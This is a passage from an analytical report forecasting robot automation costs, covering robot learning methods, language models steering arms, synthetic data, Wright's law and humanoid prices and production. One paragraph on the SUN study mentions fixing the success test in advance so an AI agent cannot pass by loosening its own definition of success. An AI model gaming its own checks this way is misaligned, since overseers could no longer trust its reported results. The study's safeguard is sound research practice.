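When prices fall slowly, an error in the cost estimates shifts the forecast date by many years. For example, it is unclear whether the $49,000 for a packer is the full labour cost or only pay. If the same doubt applies to every job, it shifts the date by about 11 years. If prices fell by 10 per cent a year, the shift would be about three years.

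Errors that differ from task to task have the opposite pattern, with a large effect on today's share and a small one on the date. Only tasks at the very edge of the distribution look cost-competitive now, either because robots really are cheap for them or because somebody underestimated the cost. Far more tasks lie just above break-even than below it, so errors wrongly include more tasks than they wrongly exclude. If two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 1.35 of the truth and the errors are random, the bell curve gives a true share today of about 0.13 per cent, less than half the published figure. The date for 10 per cent moves only from 40 years to 41, because by then the break-even line passes through the thick part of the distribution, where errors in the two directions nearly cancel out.

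Such figures can differ widely between studies. Business Today's *Think AI will take your job?* reports on a separate June 2026 study by the company Planera, which used government wage data and automation vendors' prices to estimate the yearly cost of replacing one worker.

| Occupation | Yearly cost of automation | Median yearly wage | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursing assistants | $375,100 | $42,200 | 8.9 |
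| Home health and personal care aides | $282,200 | $35,800 | 7.9 |
| Construction labourers | $285,300 | $47,100 | 6.1 |
| General maintenance and repair workers | $286,900 | $49,500 | 5.8 |
| Teaching assistants | $194,300 | $36,700 | 5.3 |
| Cashiers | $24,220 | $32,880 | 0.7 |

Planera compared the cost of robots with wages alone. If benefits and taxes make up 29 per cent of the total cost of employing a nursing assistant, as they seem to for packers, the ratio of robot cost to human cost falls from 8.9 to 6.3. If that ratio then fell by 3 per cent a year, robots would become cheaper than nursing assistants in about 60 years instead of 72. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the study says that hands-on patient care needs humanoid robots that nobody sells yet. Planera in effect estimated the cost of using robots for work that, according to Anthropic, present-day robots can do little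 of.

Cashiers are the only large occupation that Planera found cheaper to automate, using self-checkout machines. These cost less than cashiers partly because customers do the scanning, and they would not count as robots under Anthropic's definition, which requires a machine to act physically. The United States has around three million cashiers, about 2 per cent of all employees. Counting a quarter of their hours as cost-competitive would more than double the 0.3 per cent, but would bring the date for reaching 10 per cent forward by only about a year.

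## How advances in AI could break the trend

AI developers are trying to replace robots' fixed programs with skills that a robot learns once and uses in many places. If they succeed, installing and supervising robots would become cheaper even if the machines themselves did not, and the cost of robot work could fall much faster than 3 per cent a year.

### How robots learn general skills

Many of the newest control systems for handling objects are *vision-language-action models*. *JustRUA* (2026) describes these as models that learn robot control from large robot datasets, building on a model that already connects images with language. Developers first train a model on pictures and text until it can tell a mug from a bowl and link the word "handle" to the right part of a picture. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, which pair each camera image with the robot's next movement.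 The finished model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" and outputs the next short stretch of movement. After each movement, it receives new camera images and repeats the process until the mug is on the shelf.

Most of the recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot with a virtual-reality controller or a smartphone while a computer logs the images and movements. Developers then train the model to copy the person, a method called behavioural cloning. According to *SimFoundry* (2026), large teams of operators have collected months of such data with very good results, but collection is slow and expensive.

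Simulation is the main alternative. A simulated arm can attempt a task thousands of times in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings without breaking anything. But real arms sag, cameras drift out of alignment, and cloth never folds exactly as it does in the model, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on the real machine.

Training a model broadly and then on a specific task seems to work better than training a separate model for each task. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that covered 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. But the hardest tasks still need extra training. The American company Physical Intelligence collected up to nine hours of data for most of a set of difficult tasks, such as turning a key in a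 lock, and its robots succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time.

Recordings are more useful if robots with different bodies can learn from them. This is difficult because, as Gao and colleagues note, one arm may be unable to make a movement that another can. *LM-X* (2026) reports a test of three models on seven tasks, using four robots that were rare or absent in the models' original training. After the same amount of extra training on each task, the models succeeded 73.5, 50.7 and 36.4 per cent of the time. The highest rate was for the paper's own model, so it may be overstated. Still, the models could reuse some of what they had learned on other robots.

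### Which costs AI could lower

Teaching robots new tasks would raise exposure but do little to bring the 10 per cent mark closer, because cost is the tighter limit.

Moving tasks from E1 to E2 or E3 would do more, because it cuts integration cost. For example, a robot that can pick up a part lying at any angle doesn't need a conveyor to line the parts up. Rivière and Denain describe an early case in which Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots.

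Rivière and Denain also report a sceptical view that manufacturers have already given repetitive work to narrow machines and thinking to people, leaving few bottlenecks for more dexterous robots to remove. The reply is that general robots could be used by smaller firms that can't justify a custom line. Anthropic's grades support the reply, because people still spend 230 of every 1,000 working hours on E1 tasks.

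Better control would also raise output by making robots faster and more reliable, and robots that fail less often need less supervision. AI can also write the robot's program, which lowers integration cost. The table applies invented improvements of each kind to the packing robot from the earlier example, which works one shift.

| Improvement | Cost per worker-year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $46,100 | |
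| Speed rises from 80% to 100% of a person's | $36,800 | −20% |
| Success rate rises from 95% to 99% | $44,200 | −4% |
| One worker supervises 20 robots instead of seven | $40,100 | −13% |
| Integration cost falls by 80% | $30,300 | −34% |
| All four | $18,600 | −60% |

Together, the four improvements would cut costs by about as much as 30 years of the 3 per cent trend. But a better control model may also cost more to run. If computing cost $5 an hour instead of $3,000 a year, the total fall in costs would be 44 per cent instead of 60.

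Cutting integration costs would matter even more where they make up more of the total. If a robot costs 1 unit and its integration costs 5, the ratio one McKinsey partner saw in large projects, the upfront cost is 6 units. If AI cut the cost of integration by 80 per cent, the upfront cost would fall by 67 per cent, to 2 units. Prices falling by 3 per cent a year would take 40 years to bring a similar reduction, of 70 per cent.

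If integration makes up five-sixths of the packing robot's $160,000 upfront cost, an 80 per cent cut in integration costs would lower the robot's yearly cost from $35,000 to about $21,700, or by 38 per cent. At the trend rate of 3 per cent a year, a fall that large would take about 16 years. If every robot got the same cut at once, the 10 per cent mark would therefore come after 24 years instead of 40. Costs would then go back to falling 3 per cent a year unless AI kept lowering them. Nobody has measured an 80 per cent cut, and this illustration leaves out supervision, maintenance and computing.

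Software also can't reduce every integration cost. A fence around a heavy arm costs the same however good the controller is, unless the arm becomes safe enough to work without one. Programming is the part that AI has most clearly made cheaper. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no robotics expertise were randomly split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. Two teams are too few for a precise estimate, but in a later round Claude models did most of the work themselves, although Anthropic reports that they still had trouble moving the ball precisely. If programming were a quarter of integration cost, halving the cost of programming would cut integration cost by an eighth.

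### Language models that steer robot arms

General-purpose language models can now control robot arms directly, without a specialised control model. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released between July and October 2026, on a real two-armed robot. The tasks included stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and closing it, and capping a pen. The model received images from three cameras, chose a position and grip for each arm, saw the result and chose again, up to 40 times.

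Some models ran at several settings, for a total of 15 configurations, and each configuration attempted every task 20 times. Scores gave credit for partial progress, so a model that put one of three objects in the safe got 25 per cent. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness in the design.

The best models scored 45 to 48 per cent on average, mostly by completing parts of the tasks. Record scores doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. This is fast, but the estimate covers a short period. One model leads another by only 0.13 points, and the estimate drops to around 42 days if the leader doesn't count as a new record. The trend also can't continue on this scale, because a score of 48 per cent can double only once.

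Cost and speed also improved. In under two months, the lowest computing cost per subtask (a step such as putting one object in the safe) fell from $2.36 to $0.38, a factor of 6.2, and the highest speed rose from 12.4 to 54.4 subtasks an hour. No single model achieved both, since the fastest costs $4.51 per subtask and the cheapest takes more than four minutes for each one. In a fairer comparison, one setting of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was almost three times as fast as the July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost about half as much per subtask.

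Suppose a person takes ten seconds to put an object in the safe. A worker who costs $24.50 an hour then costs about 7 cents per subtask. The cheapest model costs 38 cents per subtask for computing alone and works at 4 per cent of the person's speed. If the arm had the packing robot's other costs and ran on three shifts, doing what the worker does in an hour would cost about $370, 15 times as much.

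If the speed and cost trends that Leet and colleagues fitted continued, this gap would close in about five months. They call the trends exploratory because the speed trend is based on only four record-setting results and the cost trend on three. An arm also takes time to move, however quickly the model chooses the next position. The results so far are good evidence that language models became much better at this in 2026, but they are a poor guide to how good the models will be in 2028.

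Results from other tests are mixed. According to Leet and colleagues, a separate team found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 published robot policies on 42 simulated tasks, but stopped its tests on real arms after 33 attempts because the model kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. Another team saw success rates of at least 80 per cent in seven of eight task set-ups, which took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) warns that the first tests of Astra each emphasise particular benchmarks or settings and so show only part of what it can do.

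### Cheaper training data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected questions in AI safety, cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1 per cent as much computing as leading AI models in other fields. It concludes that the limit appears to be data rather than computing.

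Several research teams now generate robot demonstrations by computer. *DemoFoundry* (2026) estimates that a generated 30-second demonstration costs about $0.77 in computing, plus about $9 of planning for each task. The same demonstration costs $2.42 when a person steers the robot, or $290 per usable hour. Generating demonstrations is therefore cheaper for a task that needs at least six, although the estimate excludes the cost of training the software that produces the images. For soft objects such as cloth, *SimWeaver* (2026) reports that a usable demonstration costs $0.03 in simulation and $2.71 on a real robot.

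A generated demonstration usually teaches a robot less than a human one, so these prices aren't directly comparable. In *AutoRSR* (2026), robots trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations did about as well as robots trained on 150 human ones, a ratio of almost seven to one. At that ratio, *SimWeaver*'s data would still cost less than a tenth as much as human data, but *DemoFoundry*'s would cost about twice as much as human data. The ratio probably differs between methods, and *DemoFoundry* aims for realistic images, which may make each of its demonstrations more useful.

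*DREAM* (2026) measures the trade-off in time. Its system took 36 minutes to prepare for one task and 95 for another, then a few seconds to generate each demonstration. It became faster overall than a human operator after 73 demonstrations on the first task and 168 on the second. About two-thirds of its simulated attempts failed the quality checks, but a person had to provide only one scan of the scene, one calibration and one instruction, whether the system made 100 demonstrations or 1,000. Robots trained on enough generated data did better than robots trained on 100 human demonstrations.

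Cheap data saves little on a single installation. Two hundred human demonstrations cost about $480 at *DemoFoundry*'s price, and nine hours of steering cost $2,600, whereas integrating the packing robot costs $120,000. Cheap data would affect the forecast mainly by letting developers train robots on many more objects, rooms and mishaps, so that each robot needs less adapting to its site and less help after installation.

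A big company can afford even large amounts of real data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot recordings, which would cost about $29m at $290 an hour. The model beat earlier ones by 10.8 percentage points on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, but succeeded only 57.4 per cent of the time. This suggests that a large amount of data alone is not enough, though a lower score from an even larger dataset would be stronger evidence.

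### New surroundings and the last few per cent

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects, places and tasks, and they advise readers not to assume that a robot can transfer its skills unless a test shows it. How much performance drops depends on what changes. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a robot successfully picked up and placed objects 91.4 per cent of the time in familiar scenes and 82.2 per cent of the time with new objects, backgrounds and clutter. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model scored 82.5 per cent on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, while a model without the same preparation scored 47.5 per cent. That test used ten attempts per task and gave credit for each completed step.

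Robots do worse on tasks they have not seen before. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, and found an average success rate of 24 per cent on such tasks. Its results on familiar tasks varied widely. It always succeeded at taking meat off a grill but never managed to put a part onto a square peg. On the low-cost test bench in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a control model called ACT succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts with familiar set-ups and 8 per cent with unfamiliar ones. ACT was one of seven models tested, and its result is not typical of the best robot models.

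None of these tests took place in a working restaurant, hospital or building site, which would combine new objects, new lighting and interruptions by people. More encouragingly, Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's models have folded laundry and tidied up in homes they had not seen before. Roboticists told them that robots deployed in warehouses succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent, but there the task is simple and the building suits the robot.

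Small failure rates matter more in longer tasks. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it completes the task 90 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 99 per cent of the time. An employer who pays somebody to fix the failures may gain more from raising task success above 90 per cent than from raising it from 50 to 90 per cent.

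Recovering from mistakes could shorten this last stretch. Leet and colleagues found that the stronger language models usually recognised a failed action and tried again. When they failed, it was often because of a mistake that retrying could not fix, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping the safe shut too early or squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach.

Robots' limited sense of touch is a separate obstacle. The bowls in the same test were too wide to hold except by pinching the thin rim. A person would have felt the rim between two fingers, but the gripper's reading after a good pinch was the same as when it had closed on nothing, so the models could find out only by trying to lift the bowl. The stronger models did this consistently, while the weaker ones often wasted moves on picking up bowls they already held. On a task that required the robot to stand bottles upright,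 only 6 of 180 attempts got even one bottle upright, though the bottles were placed awkwardly far from the arms. Better software can make up for some missing sensors, but this takes the robot extra time, and a cheap gripper with a good sense of touch may be what nursing and repair work need most.

### Whether physical work needs far more computing

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a more theoretical reason to expect delay. Moravec's paradox is that seeing and moving, which people find easy, take enormous computation, while mathematics, which people find hard, takes little. Bara adds this idea to an economic model by Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over a task once there is enough computing to do it. In Bara's version, people keep a share of national income as long as there is some essential physical task that machines cannot do.

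The numerical example assumes that an hour of human work takes 10^14 computing operations if it is cognitive and 10^21, ten million times as many, if it is physical. The world starts with 10^22 operations a year, and the supply grows by about 22 per cent a year. One billion hours of cognitive work need 10^23 operations, which become available after 11.5 years. The same amount of physical work needs 10^30, which become available after 92 years.

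Those dates depend heavily on a few inputs. Bara's introduction estimates the world's AI computing at 10^22 operations per *second*, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the starting supply should be about 3 × 10^29 operations a year. Bara writes that using one time unit throughout avoids inconsistencies, but that doesn't correct the starting value. The example's one billion hours of work is an error in the other direction, because it equals the work of only 500,000 full-time employees, whereas Americans do about 140 billion hours of physical work a year. Finally, the supply of AI computing has grown much faster than 22 per cent a year in the 2020s. The table applies these changes cumulatively, one at a time.

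| Assumptions | Years until there is enough computing for the physical work |
| --- | --- |
| As published | 92 |
| Starting supply converted from per second to per year | 6 |
| All American physical work instead of one billion hours | 30 |
| Supply doubles every year | 9 |

The assumed need for 10^21 operations an hour is also doubtful. That is about 3 × 10^17 a second, near the top of Bara's range of 10^15 to 10^18. An H100, a common data-centre chip, does roughly 10^15 operations a second and rents for about $3 an hour in *DemoFoundry*'s calculation. Computing for one robot would cost about $3 an hour at the bottom of the range, $830 at the assumed rate and $3,000 at the top. Robots already pack goods for about $23 per hour of human work, including all other costs, so the computing needed for packing must be near the bottom of the range. Bara's range also includes detailed physics simulation,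 which developers mostly run during training, so they can spread its cost over every robot that uses the model.

The paradox may still hold for harder physical work, and the example is weak evidence of how much computing a robot nurse would need. But the conclusion that people will always keep a share of income depends on assuming that some tasks can't be automated at any cost, or that computing stops growing. Whether the last physical tasks can ever be automated matters little for a forecast of when robots will do 10 per cent of work.

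### Whether automated research would speed up robotics

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and they could also do much of the programming in robotics research. But robotics also involves building, running and repairing machines. Suppose a project spends 60 per cent of its time on software and analysis and 40 per cent on physical work. If AI did the software and analysis ten times as fast, the whole project would go 2.2 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. These percentages are invented, and the true split surely differs between a laboratory that trains control models and one that designs robot hands.

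Simulation can allow some physical work to be done in software. In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent videos of some objects and a written instruction, such as to open a drawer. The agent builds a simulated copy of the scene and writes a program that defines each stage of the task, such as lining up the gripper with the handle. It tests the program in simulation and corrects whatever fails. It then oversees the training of a controller and adjusts the settings. A separate test of success is fixed before the agent writes its program, so the agent can't pass by loosening its own definition of success.

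The resulting controllers succeeded 82 per cent of the time on average across nine simulated tasks, and they produced demonstrations more than ten times as fast as a person steering a robot. For six of the nine tasks, Wang and colleagues used models trained on these demonstrations to control two kinds of physical arm without further training. People still provided the videos, the robot model and a library of basic operations. The study shows that an agent can do much of the work of teaching a robot a new skill, but it does not show that an agent can design a better gripper.

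Researchers still need physical tests, and these are slow. *VLA-REPLICA* ran more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each, or over 20 hours in total, and tried each model only once on each variant of a task because of time and physical constraints. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 75 hours at that pace. With 25 robots, it takes three hours. A rich laboratory can therefore speed up testing by buying more robots, and AI that supervises the tests and resets the objects would reduce the staff it needs. Neither makes it quick to test for wear, because accelerated testing can only estimate whether a hand will still work after five years in a kitchen.

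Robotics would therefore probably speed up less than research done entirely on computers, but even a smaller speed-up could change the forecast a lot. The 24-year wait assumes that costs fall by 5 per cent a year and robots' output rises by 2 per cent a year. If AI-assisted research doubled that rise to 4 per cent and the first-year rate of decline lasted, the wait would be about 17 years.

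## How mass production could lower robot prices

AI could lower what employers pay to install and supervise a robot. Mass production lowers the price of the robot itself, and how far the price falls depends on how many robots factories build rather than how many years pass.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in new technologies, gives the standard form, which can be written as

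cost = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

C₀ is today's cost per unit, Q₀ is the number of units made so far, and Q is the number made by some later date. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling. In Wright's own case it was 20 per cent, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021). At that rate, b is about 0.32, and a $20,000 robot would cost $16,000 once total output had doubled and $12,800 after a second doubling.

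A fixed yearly decline in cost, like the 3 per cent behind Anthropic's 40-year figure, does not depend on output. It gives the same path as a learning rate if total output grows by a constant percentage every year, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out. At a 20 per cent learning rate, total output has to grow by about 10 per cent a year to bring costs down by 3 per cent. The number of industrial robots in use grew at roughly that pace in 2025, rising 9 per cent to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. A forecaster who looks only at industrial robots therefore can't easily tell which rule applies.

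The rules give different forecasts when sales speed up or stall. If yearly output stays level, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before, and the rate at which costs fall approaches zero, as *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) notes.

Robots become the cheaper choice for a tenth of work once their cost has fallen by about 70 per cent, to 0.296 of today's level. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production (a 20 per cent learning rate), that takes ln(0.296) ÷ ln(0.8) = 5.46 doublings. The total number of robots ever built would have to reach 2^5.46, or about 44, times today's figure.

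### Humanoids and industrial arms

Multiplying the total number of robots ever built by 44 would take far fewer machines for humanoids than for industrial robots. The world will have built perhaps 100,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, while over 5 million industrial robots are already in use.

| Learning rate | Doublings for a 70 per cent fall | Rise in total output | Humanoids needed in total | Industrial robots needed in total |
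| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11.6 | 3,000 times | 300 million | 15 billion |
| 15% | 7.5 | 180 times | 18 million | 900 million |
| 20% | 5.5 | 44 times | 4.4 million | 220 million |
| 30% | 3.4 | 10.7 times | 1.1 million | 53 million |
| 40% | 2.4 | 5.2 times | 520,000 | 26 million |

The federation forecasts that factories will install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. At that pace, the total would reach 220 million after about 46 years. *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the research firm IDTechEx projects shipments of almost 1.8 million humanoids a year by 2036. If output grew smoothly to that level from about 55,000 in 2026, the total would pass 4.4 million in early 2036. At the same learning rate, the wait would therefore be more than four decades for industrial robots and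 less than ten years for humanoids.

The cost of humanoid robots falls sooner than that of industrial robots because their total output is still small and doubles quickly. It roughly quadrupled in 2026, and at a 20 per cent learning rate those two doublings cut the cost by 36 per cent. Industrial robots will need about six years for their next doubling.

This advantage shrinks if a new robot is made largely of existing parts. Hindustan Times points out that the drone industry created a market for small, efficient motors and that demand for electric cars funded better batteries. Makers of such parts have already doubled their cumulative output many times, and humanoids add little to it. Suppose a $23,000 humanoid contains $8,000 of mature parts whose price no longer changes (an invented split). If the other $15,000 falls by 70 per cent, the robot costs $12,500, or 46 per cent less than before.

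The learning rate is uncertain. Estimates for different industries run from 5 to 40 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who takes 20 per cent as a reasonable middle. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) also treats 20 per cent as common, with broad variation, but uses 25 per cent for the industry it studies because new industries have more to learn. The curve may also not apply at first. *Applying endogenous learning models* warns that it holds only for technologies already on the market, and that costs may rise before then. Humanoids are on sale in 2026, but hardly any can do a full job, so it is debatable whether the curve has started.

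### A forecast with a 50 per cent learning rate

The American investment firm ARK applied Wright's law to industrial robots in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) and estimated a learning rate of about 50 per cent. On that basis, it expected the price of a robot to fall by 50 to 60 per cent, to less than $11,000, by 2025, whereas BCG expected about $24,000 that year. ARK expected lower prices to attract new buyers and raise yearly sales from roughly 380,000 robots in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025.

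Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, less than a fifth of ARK's forecast. Sales grew by about 6 per cent a year instead of the 32 per cent the forecast required. Sales also fell short of BCG's aggressive scenario.

The 50 per cent rate rested on thin evidence. Korus wrote that robot prices had fallen by roughly half in the previous decade. If total output about doubled over those ten years, the rate is based on a single doubling and assumes that experience caused the whole fall, including any part due to cheaper electronics, new Chinese makers or a shift to smaller arms. The forecast is also inconsistent with the 50 per cent rate. Sales rising steadily to 3.4 million would have added about 12 million robots to the few million already built, which is about two doublings. At that rate, the price would fall by 75 per cent, well beyond ARK's forecast of 50 to 60 per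 cent.

The number of industrial robots in use has more than doubled since 2018, even without the boom ARK forecast. At a 50 per cent learning rate, prices should therefore have nearly halved. Either they fell less than that and the learning rate was too high, or cheaper arms failed to bring in new buyers, which would make sense where the arm is a small part of the installation's cost. In both cases, ARK's mistake is a reason not to forecast sales directly from a learning rate.

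### What humanoids cost and who buys them

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Its rival Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Chinese industry bodies have higher totals. One counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and another counted over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

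Shipment counts may differ partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree complains that its competitor Agibot counts robots with a human torso on wheels as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Counterpoint expects over 50,000 shipments in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000. Adding the roughly 20,000 from earlier years gives a total of 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2026, and the Chinese counts would take the total past 100,000.

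Few of these robots do the work that automation forecasts are about. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, 33.6 per cent are used in entertainment, 27 per cent in research and the production of training data, 19 per cent in guiding visitors in public places, 12.8 per cent in manufacturing and 4.9 per cent in logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore took about 3,900 of the 22,000 shipped in half a year. Smart Analytics Global's finding that industrial and commercial uses make up over 70 per cent may be consistent with these figures, since everything in Counterpoint's list except research and data adds up to 70.3 per cent, if entertainment counts as commercial.

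Prices have already fallen a long way. The cheapest humanoid on sale, Unitree's G1, costs about $16,000, according to *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), an article by RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to replace most human labour. The American company 1X charges $20,000 for its home robot NEO, or $499 a month. Tesla aims to sell Optimus, which is not yet available, for $20,000 to $30,000. High-end industrial humanoids cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

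IDTechEx puts the average selling price of a humanoid robot at about $114,700 in 2024 and expects it to fall 17 per cent a year, to around $37,000 by 2030. Unitree's average was already about $23,000 in 2025, so the two averages must cover different machines. A business buying humanoids for a car plant probably pays closer to IDTechEx's price, because Unitree's average includes small models.

These prices give a rough check on the learning rate. If total output of humanoids doubled every six months, as Epoch AI estimates, it grew about sixteenfold between 2023 and 2025. Unitree's average price fell by 72 per cent over those four doublings, or 27 per cent per doubling, though smaller models account for part of the fall. According to RethinkX, Goldman Sachs found that manufacturing costs fell by about 40 per cent in 2025, or 23 per cent per doubling over two doublings. IDTechEx's price path,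 combined with Smart Analytics Global's forecast of half a million shipments in 2030, implies a fall of only 13 or 14 per cent per doubling.

If the price of humanoids fell 27 per cent with each doubling of the total number built, it would be 70 per cent lower after about 1.5 million had been built. At 13.5 per cent per doubling, the same drop would take 34 million robots.

### A general-purpose robot for under $20,000

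In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new…*). Some humanoids already cost less than that, so the uncertainty must be mostly about whether robots will have the required abilities. The site lists progress in learning from video as a reason for a higher estimate, and robots' need for human teleoperation on complex tasks as a reason for a lower one.

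Whether a cheap humanoid can do a task today depends a great deal on whether the task requires its hands. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which nine language models wrote code to steer a simulated G1. Every model could walk the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put five dishes in the rack. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they did it by squeezing the box between the robot's palms. The simulation may understate what the robot's fingers can do, but it would take other evidence to show that a real G1 can load a dishwasher.

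Humanoids from the American company Figure do better, completing 56 per cent of attempts at tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Owners of 1X's NEO can book a remote human expert for chores the robot can't do alone, so people still do some of the work, and the robot's $20,000 price does not cover all of the labour.

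The best-documented factory work comes from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a Figure robot placed over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. One worker on a normal shift would have worked more hours over the ten-month pilot. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the site's 5G coverage.

### From $100,000 to a dollar an hour

Todd starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year. A thousandfold rise in output is ten doublings, and if each doubling cuts the price by 20 per cent, the price falls to about $10,000. Humanoids contain a tenth as much material as a car, so he thinks it plausible that the price could eventually drop to $1,000, or $2,000 if fine motor control stays difficult to manufacture.

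A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs $0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds about $0.03. Running the control software might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to fall by a factor of three each year and become negligible within six years. He concludes that a humanoid will eventually cost less than $1 an hour. RethinkX estimates $0.25 an hour, excluding electricity and maintenance, by assuming that a robot works 22 hours a day for five years.

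These costs are per hour of running time, and they assume a robot that is never idle and needs no installation or supervision. If the packing robot in the earlier example cost $10,000 instead of $40,000 and nothing else changed, a worker-year from it would cost $41,100 instead of $46,100, a saving of 11 per cent. IDTechEx is more careful than Todd. It expects less than $5 an hour around 2030 only in industrial settings that keep the robot busy, and it warns against comparing that figure directly with a human wage.

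Mass production brings the 10 per cent mark much closer only if the robot is also a standard product that works soon after delivery. Makers could then include in the price some of the engineering that customers now pay for at each site, and the cost of that engineering per robot would also fall as volume grew.

Somebody also has to buy the robots while they are still too expensive for most work. If humanoids cost $23,000 each once 100,000 have been built, and the learning rate is 20 per cent, buyers would spend about $41 billion on the next 4.3 million. The same robots would cost about $29 billion at the final price of $6,800, so buyers would pay about $12 billion extra to bring the price down. A few large companies or one government could afford to lose that much, but whether they would risk it depends on how confident they were in the learning rate.

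### How fast output could grow

Todd suggests that car factories could switch to making robots, as they switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1,500 kilograms. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots, factories could make roughly a billion a year, and they could perhaps reach that rate in under five years. Without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, though Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make this 2 to 10 times faster.

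Weight is a crude measure because a car contains few of the parts that are scarce in a robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at the parts and the factories separately. They began with how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
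| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the trend for humanoids, because most buyers want them for research or marketing. They have more confidence in the trend for four-legged robots, which already inspect and guard industrial sites. Chinese makers sell these for over 90 per cent less than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics does, and the simplest costs about $1,600.

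To see how sudden demand affects production, the report compares yearly growth before and after past shocks. In the Second World War, yearly growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. After the war in Ukraine began, yearly growth in world output of small attack drones rose from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Governments directed whole industries in the wartime cases, which no robot maker can do, but demand for a machine that could replace most manual labour might be far larger than the demand for tanks.

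The time it takes to build factories limits how soon mass production can begin. Tesla's plant in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after ground-breaking, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. New plants in the West usually take two years or more, though refitting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

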